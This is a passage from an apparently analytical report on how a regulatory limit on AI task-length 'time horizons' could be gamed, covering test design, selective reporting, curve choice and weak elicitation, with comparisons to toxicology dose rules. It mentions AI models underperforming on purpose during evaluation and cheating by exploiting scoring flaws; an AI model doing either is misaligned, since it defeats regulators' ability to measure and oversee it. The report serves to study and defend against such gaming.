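The cost *c* is also smaller than it looks, since it includes only what a developer spends because of the law. A developer that would run much the same evaluation for its own engineers can submit the result at little extra cost, so the ratio *c/b* is close to zero and no practical error rate would deter a gamble. Public money also lowers *c*. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a regulator that pays a share of a company's testing costs while the company chooses the size of each trial. By the cost-to-profit rule, a regulator that paid half the cost of a horizon test would have to halve the error rate it tolerated.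 An application fee would raise *c* and let the regulator tolerate a higher error rate.

Developers may also spread the cost of one test suite over many systems. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator should correct for the number of claims tested to the extent that research costs do not rise with that number. Most of the cost of a suite probably comes from creating its tasks, so a developer might test ten versions of a system on the same suite for little more than the cost of testing one. Under this approach, the tolerated error rate for each version would then be close to a tenth of the rate for a single system.

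### Letting the company choose the size of the test

Tetenov left open how a regulator should respond when companies choose both the cost and the precision of their trials. Hossain and colleagues address much of this question by letting the company choose its sample size. They prove that a company with a substandard product, if it applies at all, chooses the smallest sample the regulator allows. They define a critical error rate, at which a company whose product exactly meets the standard breaks even. Below this rate, only companies with good products apply, so lowering it further can only deter some of them or make their products fail. A regulator that wants to minimise errors should therefore never set the rate below the critical one.

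In the earlier example, clearance was worth the cost of ten suites and the smallest test was one suite, so the critical error rate would be 10%. The table compares this rate with the upper-bound rule's 2.5%, again for developers who know their systems' true horizons.

| True horizon | Suites bought at 2.5% | Chance of clearance | Suites bought at 10% | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 3 | 81% | 2 | 85% |
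| 5 h | 4 | 60% | 3 | 74% |
| 5.5 h | 1 | 14% | 3 | 60% |
| 7 h | 0 | 0% | 1 | 17% |

No developer with a system above the limit would test at either rate. The looser rule clears more of the systems that are below the limit. It also shifts testing towards systems near the limit, where evidence is most useful to a regulator, although developers of systems further below it test less. But the case for the looser rule depends on the regulator knowing what clearance is worth to developers. If it were worth twenty suites, even developers of systems above the limit would find testing worthwhile at 10%, for horizons of up to about 9.3 hours, while none of them would at 2.5%. A regulator unsure of the value therefore has a good reason to prefer the stricter rule.

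Hossain and colleagues compare their model with public figures on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. They conclude that a 5% error rate is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category, but that the critical rate for a cancer drug earning around $5 billion is between 10% and 20%. The match with 5% only weakly supports the model, because their revenue range for cancer drugs, $1.5 billion to $50 billion, would fit many different rates.

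They also point out that relaxing a very strict test brings in companies whose products are only slightly better than the standard, and many of those products fail. The failure rate among good products that companies submit can therefore rise even as the share of all good products that go unapproved falls. A regulator that recorded only the AI systems that were tested could wrongly conclude that the looser rule was doing more harm.

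### Menus of tests and tests that can stop at any time

A regulator that doesn't know how confident each developer is could offer several tests at different prices. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, work out which menus of tests lead companies to reveal their beliefs by the test they choose. Suppose clearance is worth $10 million. A strict test costs $1 million and clears 60% of systems below the limit and 1% of those above it. A lenient test costs $3 million and clears 90% of systems below the limit and 10% of those above it. A developer that is 90% sure its system is below the limit chooses the lenient test, because it expects to gain $5.2 million from that test and $4.4 million from the strict one. A developer that is only 30% sure chooses the strict test, because it expects to gain $0.9 million from that test and $0.4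 million from the lenient one. A developer that knows its system is above the limit expects to lose money on either test.

Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator using such menus can match the error rates of one that knew every company's beliefs, at almost no extra financial cost. They assume that a product is either good or bad, that companies care only about average profit, and that nobody can alter the results. The lenient test would also create a political problem for a horizon law, because companies would pay the extra $2 million for an easier standard without providing any more evidence. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) extends work on menus to cases where the data also depend on quantities that don't matter to the regulator and that the company may not know. The steepness of METR's curve would be one such quantity if the law referred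 only to the horizon.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) more directly addresses the problem of stopping early on a lucky result in Singham and Shanthikumar's model. It lets a company look at its results as they arrive and stop whenever it likes. The regulator keeps a running evidence score that works like the winnings of someone who bets, at fair or worse odds, that the product is good. The score starts at 1. If the product is bad, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, whatever stopping rule the company follows, and the chance that the score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. With a $1 million entry cost and a $1 billion market, the regulator could clear a system when its score reached 1,000. That gives the same 0.1% error rate as the cost-to-profit rule, and a developer gains nothing by waiting for a lucky moment.

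The company in this model pays once to enter and nothing for each further round, so the model cannot be used to predict how much precision a developer would choose. For a horizon test, where new long tasks are expensive, the cost of each round probably matters more than the entry cost.

### A model of AI providers

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that sell access to AI models. A provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results, up to a cap set by the size of the market. The tolerated error rate is again the fee divided by the cap. The regulator sees only the system's outputs, and the provider must prove that it complies.

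The paper's main result is that a regulator can use this approach to keep out every provider that breaks a requirement, and keep in every provider that meets it, only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant systems must also include its own boundary. Checklists often fail the mixture condition. Suppose a law set separate 8-hour limits for cybersecurity and software engineering and cleared only systems below both. One system solves 70% of 8-hour security tasks and 20% of 8-hour engineering tasks, and a second does the reverse, so each is above the limit in one field. A service that sends every task to one of the two at random solves 45% in both fields. It would pass, even though a user who tried a few times would reach the system that is stronger at their task.

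More testing wouldn't help, because the mixture's true average is 45%. The regulator would have to accept such services or write a stricter rule that also excluded some compliant systems. A single limit on the share of 8-hour tasks solved avoids the problem, because a mixture of systems that each solve at least half also solves at least half. METR's horizon may not have this property, because it comes from a fitted curve that also depends on results on shorter tasks.

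Singh and colleagues test their scheme on simulated data and on image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a classifier trained to rely less on the picture's background earned a licence at the cap. One that often relied on the background never earned back its fee. These results show that the scheme works if providers follow their financial interest, as Singh and colleagues assume. Nobody has tried it on real providers.

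### Does a stricter regulator get more evidence?

The cost-to-profit rule is mainly meant to deter bad applicants. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines how much applicants learn and reveal. In its model, neither the company nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, although the company has the better estimate. The company can run up to two experiments, each of which publicly succeeds or fails, and then submit the product or withdraw it. The two disagree only in that the regulator wants a higher standard than the company does.

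In a simple case worked out from their formulas, the company estimates quality at 0.40 if its product is the better type and 0.20 if it is the worse type. Without a regulator, it would sell either product untested, because experiments cost money and don't raise average quality. But the regulator requires an estimate of 0.42, so neither product can enter the market untested. One success raises the better product's estimate to 0.50, while the worse product needs two successes, which raise its estimate to 0.33 and then 0.43. The company experiments because it needs the regulator's consent, even though neither side values certainty for its own sake. Buyers are then less uncertain about the products that reach them, and the model predicts that they will use more of those products.

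This supports the idea behind the upper-bound rule, that a company produces more evidence when doubt counts against it. But Carpenter and colleagues compare regulation with no regulation, not one confidence bound with another. They also assume that even the worse type of company can afford experiments and that good results can meet the regulator's standard. These assumptions rule out the collapse in testing near the limit that occurs in the model of Hossain and colleagues. Together, the two models suggest that stricter rules increase testing up to a point, beyond which the developers closest to the limit stop testing. That point depends on the cost of tests and the value of clearance, and nobody has measured either for a horizon law.

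### Missing from the models

All of the models simplify the relationship between company and regulator. Tetenov's company applies once and has no reputation to protect, whereas an AI developer would submit new systems to the same regulator every few months. If the regulator caught a developer hoping to pass one test by luck, it could demand a larger test of the next system, so it might be able to tolerate an error rate higher than *c/b*. The models with a sample size also assume that errors average out as the sample grows, but errors in the human times or the choice of curve do not.

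For a horizon law, the most serious omission from these models is the company's influence over the test result. Singham and Shanthikumar's company must report all its data, Carpenter and colleagues assume unbiased experiments, and Bates and colleagues state that their model has no hidden action that affects the outcome. These assumptions are reasonable for a well-run drug trial, since a company cannot choose whether patients recover. But an AI developer can lower its system's score by spending less on elicitation, and under a horizon law a low score earns clearance. A developer with a 16-hour system could spend little on elicitation, pay for four full suites, report every run and obtain a narrow interval around 4 hours. In the models, spending that much on testing shows that a company is confident in its product, but here it would show only that the developer expected a low score.

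## Ways to narrow an interval without better evidence

Under an upper-bound rule, a developer benefits from a low upper end, however it is achieved. Measured in doublings, the upper end is the point estimate plus 1.96 standard errors, so a developer can lower it by reporting a smaller standard error or a lower estimate. Paying for new tasks is an honest way to reduce the standard error, but it usually costs more than making extra runs on old tasks, repeating the whole test until the upper end is low enough, choosing a favourable curve or giving the system poor tools.

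### Extra runs on the same tasks

METR makes six runs per task. Once a task exists, another run costs only computer time and some checking, so a developer that wanted a narrower interval might make sixty. How much this would help depends on why the results vary. If a system attempts *N* tasks *R* times each, the variance of its success rate (the square of the standard error) is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{N \times R}$$

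*B*, the variance between tasks, measures how much the system's chance of success differs from one task to another. *W*, the variance within tasks, measures how much results differ between runs on the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

GPT-5's record on tasks near its horizon gives rough values for *B* and *W*. It always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task was 50%, the value at which runs vary most, then *B* is 0.167 and *W* is 0.083. The table compares several tests with a test of one run per task.

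| Test | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run per task | 100% | 100% |
| 6 runs per task | 72% | 85% |
| Unlimited runs per task | 67% | 82% |
| 1 run per task, 6 times as many tasks | 17% | 41% |

Six runs cut the variance by 28%, and unlimited runs would cut it by a third. If the horizon's standard error shrinks in the same proportion, a developer that already makes six runs could narrow its interval by only another 4%. For the 4-hour system from the earlier examples, with an 8-hour limit and one suite, the chance of clearance under the upper-bound rule would rise from 37% to 40%. Four suites would raise it to 91%.

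The developer would gain far more from miscalculating the standard error. If it counted the six runs on each task as independent results, it would get the figure in the table's last row, which is about half the true standard error for its test. The 4-hour system would then have a 76% chance of clearance, and a system exactly at the limit would have a 17% chance instead of 2.5%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, measured this mistake on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. They ran 16 AI models on each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the typical model, an interval that treated all runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. Unlimited repeats could have narrowed the correct interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. These were short exercises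 run at one setting of the models' randomness, so the percentages may not carry over to long tasks. But METR's data have the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all passes or all failures, compared with the actual 83%.

METR avoids the mistake in its own intervals by using a bootstrap that draws whole families of tasks before runs. This also guards against a subtler version, in which a developer writes twenty variants of one task and counts them as twenty tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a family of one, not 16 times.

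Some repetition is still worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues show that a fixed budget buys the most precision when the number of runs per task is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new task}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

With the GPT-5 values, six runs per task would be best if a new task cost 72 times as much as a run. If it cost 300 times as much, the best number would be about 12, although moving from six to 12 would narrow the interval by only 2%. Each task also needs at least two runs because, with only one, nobody can estimate *B* and *W* separately, so a regulator could not tell how much further repeats would help.

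### An interval for one suite or for all similar tasks

All of this assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger population. If the law instead defined the horizon as a system's performance on one named suite, the choice of tasks would no longer be a source of error, and only *W* would contribute to the standard error. With six runs, the standard error would fall from 0.61 doublings to about 0.17, and with enough runs it would fall almost to zero.

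*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that defining the result as performance on a fixed set of questions suits a driving-theory exam with published questions, where the aim is for people to know those particular answers. In most evaluations, people care about the ability behind the answers, so the choice of questions has to count as a source of error.

A horizon law presumably concerns what a system can do outside the test. Suppose a system's horizon over all similar tasks is exactly 8 hours. If the law used the narrower interval for a named suite, the system would have about a 29% chance of clearance after six runs per task. That chance would approach 50% as the number of runs grew, so a developer could turn the upper-bound rule into a point-estimate rule using only computer time.

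GPT-5 illustrates the danger of ignoring the choice of tasks when calculating an interval. On METR's first suite, such an interval would have run from a little under 2 hours to a little under 3. METR's estimate on the enlarged suite was 3 hours 34 minutes, well above that range. METR (2026) attributes such changes in estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

One legitimate way to remove much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks is to compare two systems on the same tasks, since an unusually easy suite raises both scores. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. If the analyst compares them problem by problem and averages over repeated answers, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. Repeated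 answers help much more in such comparisons, because differences between runs are often the larger part of the remaining error.

A law could use this by placing a system in the stricter class if it outperformed a named reference system. Regulators would then have to keep the reference system available for testing. They still wouldn't know its true horizon in hours any better, so the approach suits a legislature that cares more about applying stricter rules to systems that outperform today's than about any particular number of hours.

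### Testing until the result is favourable

A system exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of clearance in a single test under the upper-bound rule. If its developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

The tests are independent only if each uses new tasks. If all ten used the same suite with six runs per task, they would share most of their error, and the chance would be only about 6%. New long tasks are expensive, so this gives some protection, which would weaken if good tasks became cheap.

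Makers of generic drugs in the United States could once report selectively in this way. They must show that the body absorbs the generic at about the same rate and to the same extent as the original. A study can fail to show this simply because it has too few subjects, much as a small horizon test can leave the upper end above the limit. According to *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data* (2009), a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), companies that had run several studies generally submitted only a passing one, and the agency seldom learnt of the others. The rule requires companies to submit every study, with full reports of those they rely on and at least summaries of the rest. The agency can refuse to accept an application that leaves any out. It introduced the rule as a precaution, as it knew of no harm to patients from the missing studies.

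FDA had to define which studies counted. Its rule covers the formulation submitted for approval and versions with minor differences, such as colour or flavour. It leaves out more distant versions tried during development, because FDA wanted to limit the number of studies its staff had to review. A horizon law would need a similar definition, because an AI developer can make a slightly different version of a system in minutes by changing its instructions or tools. Without a definition, the developer could test ten near-copies and describe each test as the first.

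For reporting to help, the regulator also has to base its decision on all the tests. If it sees ten tests but still clears the system based on the best one, the chance of clearing a system at the limit stays at 22%. If it pools all ten, the standard error falls by a factor of about three and that chance returns to 2.5%.

A regulator could also make failures harder to hide by requiring developers to register each test before it starts. But registration does little if the developer can run the same tasks privately first. With the GPT-5 values, the results of two six-run tests on the same tasks correlate at 0.92, so a developer could predict the official result closely and register only the tests it expected to pass. Registration therefore works best with tasks that the developer has not seen.

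Even a developer that registers one test and reports every run can improve its chance of clearance by choosing when to stop. Suppose it adds one suite at a time, recalculates the interval after each and stops as soon as the upper end falls below the limit. With up to ten suites, a system exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of being cleared. This works even when the regulator knows the standard error, whereas the early stopping in Singham and Shanthikumar's model does not.

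The simplest remedy is to fix the number of suites in advance. The law could instead widen the interval to allow for repeated looks at the results. For ten equally spaced looks, replacing 1.96 standard errors with about 2.56 brings the chance back to 2.5%. The 4-hour system would then have roughly a 77% chance of meeting the standard at four suites, down from 91%, but its developer could stop earlier after a good result or continue after a bad one.

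More general methods let a developer stop testing at any moment. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) adapt them to question sets in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For every possible success rate, the tester keeps a running score of the evidence against it, similar to the betting score of Chugg and colleagues. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out a rate once its score reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every step. Hsu and Shekhar also use earlier models' results to choose the most informative next question, although choosing at random sometimes worked better.

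The guarantee applies to a model's average performance on a fixed set of questions, so it protects against early stopping but not against an unrepresentative set. For a horizon law, the tester would have to draw new tasks at random from a wider pool.

A rule can also require testing to stop once the result is clear in either direction. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for controlling false statements by AI models that ends as soon as the upper bound falls below a threshold or the lower bound rises above it. If a horizon law included such a rule, a developer could not keep testing in the hope of reversing a clearly bad result.

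### Choosing the curve and the people

A horizon comes from a fitted curve, so a developer that can choose the curve after seeing the results can lower its estimate without another run. In March 2026, METR compared its standard curve with about ten alternatives. Some used the same slope for every system, some included a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, and others had a shape estimated from the data.

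Suppose the standard curve is correct and a system's true horizon is exactly at the limit. Under the upper-bound rule, the system would have a 2.5% chance of clearance. If its developer instead chose a curve that gave a 35% lower estimate, the largest reduction METR found for recent systems, that chance would rise to 17% with one suite and 53% with four. The developer gains more from this choice when it tests more, because with less testing the interval is wide enough to cover much of the difference between the curves.

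METR tested how well each curve predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve with a shared slope did best, but several others, including the standard one, were close. Developers could therefore defend several choices of curve on statistical grounds.

Developers could also combine choices. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 5 hours 9 minutes when METR used only private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times and allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks. METR warned readers not to rely heavily on the adjusted figures, but each step has a reasonable justification, and together they would clear the model under a point-estimate rule with an 8-hour limit. The upper-bound rule would be harder to satisfy because the top of its interval could be no more than about 1.55 times the estimate. That precision would take roughly four of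 the suites in the earlier examples.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. One version also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are roughly equally difficult for AI systems. On all 12 of their measures, their models predicted results better than a straight-line model with a shared slope.

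The effect on horizons was largest for older systems. Six had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the competing curves were almost the same. The choice between these particular curves would therefore matter greatly for a 10-minute limit and much less for an 8-hour one. It could matter again at higher limits, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length on much longer tasks.

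The curve affects the width of the interval as well as its centre. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, recalculated horizons with a method that relied only on tasks of similar length and got somewhat wider intervals. METR's curve narrows the interval by using results from much shorter and longer tasks, but the extra precision is real only if the curve has the right shape.

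A legislature would not avoid the problem by using the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) instead of 50%, because this would only change which curve developers preferred. METR found that alternative curves raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, so developers would want to keep the standard one. METR also notes that its curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit short and long tasks separately. A system that improved on very hard tasks could therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

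The choice of people to time matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Faster people make the tasks count as shorter, which lowers the system's horizon. The maintainers Kwa and colleagues timed were much faster than outside contractors, so a developer that timed its own engineers on familiar software could report a much lower horizon than METR would. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised systems' horizons by 28 to 47%, so a developer would prefer to leave them out.

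*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effect of such design choices shrinks only if the analyst averages over several designs. A law could specify one curve and one procedure for timing people before any test begins. It could also list several acceptable curves and use the highest upper end among their intervals. That would stop developers from benefiting from the choice, but it would make clearance harder for systems truly below the limit.

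### Weak elicitation

A developer can follow every rule about tasks, reporting and curves and still get a low estimate by testing a badly equipped system. Suppose a system has a true horizon of 11.3 hours, but poor tools and a small budget halve the horizon it shows in testing. The table shows its chance of being cleared under an 8-hour limit.

| Suites | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule |
|---|---|---|
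| 1 | 13% | 79% |
| 4 | 37% | 95% |
| 16 | 91% | over 99% |

Every clearance in the table is false. With proper elicitation and one suite, the chance of clearance would have been 0.3% under the upper-bound rule and 21% under the point-estimate rule. The upper-bound rule protects much better when the test is small, because its safety margin offsets some of the bias. But the margin shrinks as testing grows, and a developer willing to pay for sixteen suites would almost always be cleared. Changing the confidence level can't prevent this, because the interval measures only how much results would vary if the developer repeated the same poor test.

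Weak elicitation need not affect every task to lower a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model from Anthropic, passed around 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The post speculates that Anthropic had been cautious about training that skill. A weakness in one subject can lower the estimated horizon for software work in general, and a developer could produce the same effect by withholding a few security tools during the test.

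Developers could also try to influence how runs are marked. METR looks for runs in which a system has cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Developers normally want reviewers to accept doubtful successes, but under a horizon law they would want them rejected, because each rejection lowers the estimate.

Removing failures on easy tasks can lower the estimated horizon, as it did for Opus 4.6, so a developer could also gain by making its system more reliable on trivial tasks. This is good engineering, but it doesn't reduce the system's ability on long tasks.

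Detecting weak elicitation requires evidence from outside the interval. METR adjusts the tools on its practice tasks and checks whether the system had a large enough budget to finish its work. A regulator could also require results at several budgets. If the success rate was still climbing at the largest one, the developer had probably stopped too soon. This test would detect a budget that was too small, but not a missing tool.

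METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two further checks on GPT-5. OpenAI answered a checklist about how it had trained and prepared the model, which made METR more confident that the measured ability was not misleadingly low. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares such underperformance to diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The checklist depends on honest answers from the developer, and OpenAI had no horizon limit to stay under when it answered.

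### Too few long tasks

A suite with too few difficult tasks limits what even an honest developer can show. Suppose a suite has ten tasks long enough to challenge a system, and the system fails three of them every time and passes everything else. Each bootstrap resample contains ten of these tasks drawn with replacement, so the chance that it includes none of the three failures is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8%. In those resamples the system passes every task, and the fitted horizon is infinite. The interval excludes only the top 2.5% of resamples, so its upper end is infinite too. A thousand runs on each task wouldn't change this, because the system would still fail the same three tasks.

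Something close to this happened with the strongest systems on METR's enlarged suite. METR notes that the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrained the right-hand side of the curve. The published intervals had finite upper ends, but these depended on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Testing against an 8-hour limit would require many tasks near 8 hours. A 4-hour system with the slope used in the first example passes about a third of 8-hour tasks. With one run per task, its developer would need about 35 of these tasks for a 50% chance of showing, from them alone, that the system's success rate on them is below one half, and about 70 for an 80% chance. METR's enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Results on shorter tasks can make up some of the difference, but only through the fitted curve. Systems near the limit also need to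 be tested on tasks longer than the limit, because results on both sides of it determine where the curve crosses 50%.

An upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to want longer tasks, whoever builds them. Developers may not be able to rely on AI systems to build these tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

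## Confidence-limit rules in chemical safety, land clean-up and Medicare

Toxicologists use animal studies to set safe doses for people. Since the 1980s they have argued over which statistic to use, a choice much like the one a horizon law would involve. The statistic affects whether a company gains from paying for a larger study. A company usually wants a high safe dose, because people are then allowed to take in more of its product, so the cautious end of the confidence interval is the lower one, as in drug trials.

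### How a small study can raise the permitted dose

In a typical study, researchers give each of several groups of animals a different dose of a chemical and compare them with an undosed control group. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which they find no statistically significant harm. To set a limit such as an acceptable daily intake, regulators divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors that allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

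A group may show no significant harm because the dose is harmless or because the group is too small. EFSA's *General considerations* (2017), a set of workshop slides from the European Food Safety Authority, compares this to drawing balls from a container in which 10% are red. A draw of ten balls has a 35% chance of including no red ones, while for a draw of 50 the chance would be about 0.5%.

Haber and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling*, show that a larger study can lower the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). In their example, the same fraction of animals is harmed at 100 mg per kilogram of body weight per day in a small study and a large one. With 10 animals per group, the harm is not statistically significant, so 100 mg may become the NOAEL. With 50 per group, it is significant and the NOAEL drops to the next dose down, 50 mg, so a company that tests five times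 as many animals ends up with half the permitted dose.

The table shows how much group size matters in a standard test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided at the 5% level) when no control animals are harmed.

| Animals per group | Share harmed before the result is significant | Chance that a dose harming 20% of animals shows no significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 88% |
| 20 | 25% | 63% |
| 50 | 10% | 2% |

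The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) resembles the lower-bound rule for time horizons. A dose counts as harmful only if even the low end of the plausible range for the extra harm is above zero. A smaller study creates more uncertainty, which tends to raise the NOAEL and so favours the company. If the regulator instead used a point estimate, such as the dose at which the observed harm reached 10%, a small study could put that dose too high or too low.

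The NOAEL depends on judgement as well as statistics, since assessors can decide that a statistically significant change is too small to matter or that a non-significant one is real. In an example from EFSA, different ways of judging one set of kidney weights gave NOAELs from 25 to 300 mg/kg. A sceptical assessor could therefore refuse to reward a weak study, but a company couldn't predict whether that would happen.

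Such studies can miss a large amount of harm. In *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) re-examined ten substances that expert bodies had already assessed and calculated how much harm the data could not rule out at the NOAEL. Where researchers had counted harmed animals, the upper bounds ranged from about 3% to 30%. For the fungicide famoxadone, the data could not rule out cataracts in up to 29% of the animals that would not otherwise have developed them.

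### The benchmark dose

The newer method starts with an amount of harm instead of a significance test. An analyst chooses a small benchmark response, often a 10% extra risk of some injury, and fits a curve to the results from all the dose groups. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that response. Regulators normally take the lower end of the benchmark dose's confidence interval, called the BMDL, and then apply the same uncertainty factors as in the older method.

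A larger study narrows the interval, which on average raises its lower end towards the benchmark dose. In the example from Haber and colleagues, the BMDL is close to 50 mg with 10 animals per group and higher with 50, while the NOAEL falls from 100 mg to 50 mg. Under the BMDL, the company with the better study gets the higher permitted dose, as it would under the upper-bound rule, except that the BMDL is a lower bound.

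Better data can greatly increase the amount of a chemical that a regulator permits. In another of EFSA's illustrations, informative data give an interval from 60 to 90 mg/kg and uninformative data give one from 0.12 to 120 mg/kg. A regulator working from the lower ends would permit 500 times as much of the chemical with the informative data. The upper end is also useful to the company because it indicates how much higher the lower end (the BMDL) might have been with better data. A developer could similarly use the lower end of its system's time-horizon interval to judge how far more testing might bring the upper end down.

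Moving to the benchmark dose loosens some limits and tightens others. Hardy and colleagues give two examples from studies with ten animals per group. In the body-weight example, the NOAEL was 76 mg/kg and the BMDL was 170. In the stomach-disorder example, the NOAEL was 450 and the BMDL was 171, and the data could not exclude an extra risk of about 47% at the NOAEL. The two measures are similar on average, so the change mostly helps companies with informative data and hurts the rest.

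A higher BMDL raises the permitted dose in proportion, whereas clearance under a horizon limit is all or nothing. The BMDL's incentive is closer to that of the graduated payments that Singham and Shanthikumar studied. But a higher permitted dose is worth money only if people's intake is near it. A company whose product exposes people to a hundredth of the limit has little reason to pay to test more animals under either method.

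The incentive also weakens if regulators go back to the old method when the data are poor. Haber and colleagues discuss studies in dogs, which usually have small groups and so produce wide intervals. They suggest that an assessor who thinks dogs are especially relevant to people might prefer the NOAEL to a very low BMDL. There may be good biological reasons for that choice, but a company that expected it would no longer expect to be penalized for imprecise data. A horizon law would have the same weakness if the regulator could switch to the point estimate whenever the interval looked too wide to be useful.

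### What the European and British bodies concluded

EFSA's scientific committee has preferred the benchmark dose to the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) since 2009. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) repeats that preference, makes the method unconditional for EFSA's own work and strongly recommends it to companies that submit dossiers. It notes that studies with low statistical power tend to give higher NOAELs, but its main reasons are scientific, and it does not base its case on how companies will behave. The benchmark dose uses all the data, is tied to a known size of effect and comes with an interval that measures the uncertainty.

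The argument about incentives is more explicit in work by the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), a group of independent experts who advise the government. An annex to COT's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) repeats Haber and colleagues' point that the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) discourages larger, better-designed studies in favour of smaller, less powerful ones.

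COT is more cautious than the annex might suggest, and sees the benchmark dose as a complement to the NOAEL, not a replacement. It doubts how many existing studies suit the method and notes that users may not understand how the software works. It is also concerned about analysts keeping only the data sets that produce a tidy curve, which could bias the result even if each interval were correct. The NOAEL may also be the only practical choice when harm appears only at the highest dose. COT concludes that the benchmark dose method has considerable value and asks for clearer guidance on using it.

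The United States has a similar mixture. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prefers the benchmark dose, but according to its 2017 web page *Benchmark Dose Software*, the NOAEL will still be needed. After forty years, and despite broad agreement on the statistics, the older measure is still used alongside the newer one.

### Did companies run larger studies?

The claim that the NOAEL discourages large studies rests on reasoning. Neither Haber and colleagues nor COT's annex offers data on what companies did. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of group sizes before and after regulators adopted the benchmark dose, so it isn't known whether companies changed their group sizes in response.

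Most of the published comparisons apply both methods to the same finished studies. They can show that one method uses the data better, but not that anyone collected more data. Attempts to find out how often NOAELs are wrong have the same limitation. *The Extended Statistical Analysis of Toxicity Tests Using Standardised Effect Sizes (SESs)*, a 2014 reanalysis of nine published papers, concluded that the NOAEL was too high in four of the seven studies that reported one. That fits the theory, but seven studies is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show why the researchers chose their group sizes.

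There are several reasons to expect a weak response. Companies generally follow OECD test guidelines, which cover the number of dose groups and the number of animals in each. If a guideline sets a minimum group size, a company can't exploit the NOAEL by running a tiny study, although it still has no reason to exceed the minimum. The guidelines also date from when the NOAEL was the standard approach. According to COT's annex, they are designed to detect statistically significant effects, so researchers often use few dose levels to have more animals at each.

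A benchmark-dose analysis usually benefits from more dose levels. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the same total number of animals over more doses, and in 2017 they asked for the guidelines to be revised. More and colleagues repeated the request in 2022. In 2026, *Quantitative evaluation of genotoxicity data for risk assessment and regulatory decision-making*, a paper on chemicals that damage DNA, still called for guidelines to include additional dose groups. A company wanting to respond to the new incentive would have had to depart from the standard design.

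Animal welfare, however, is a reason to run smaller studies. COT's annex notes that an attraction of the benchmark dose is that it can extract the same information from fewer animals. A company could therefore use it to run a smaller study instead of a more precise one. The prediction about incentives would be confirmed only if companies produced more evidence in total, not just better evidence per animal.

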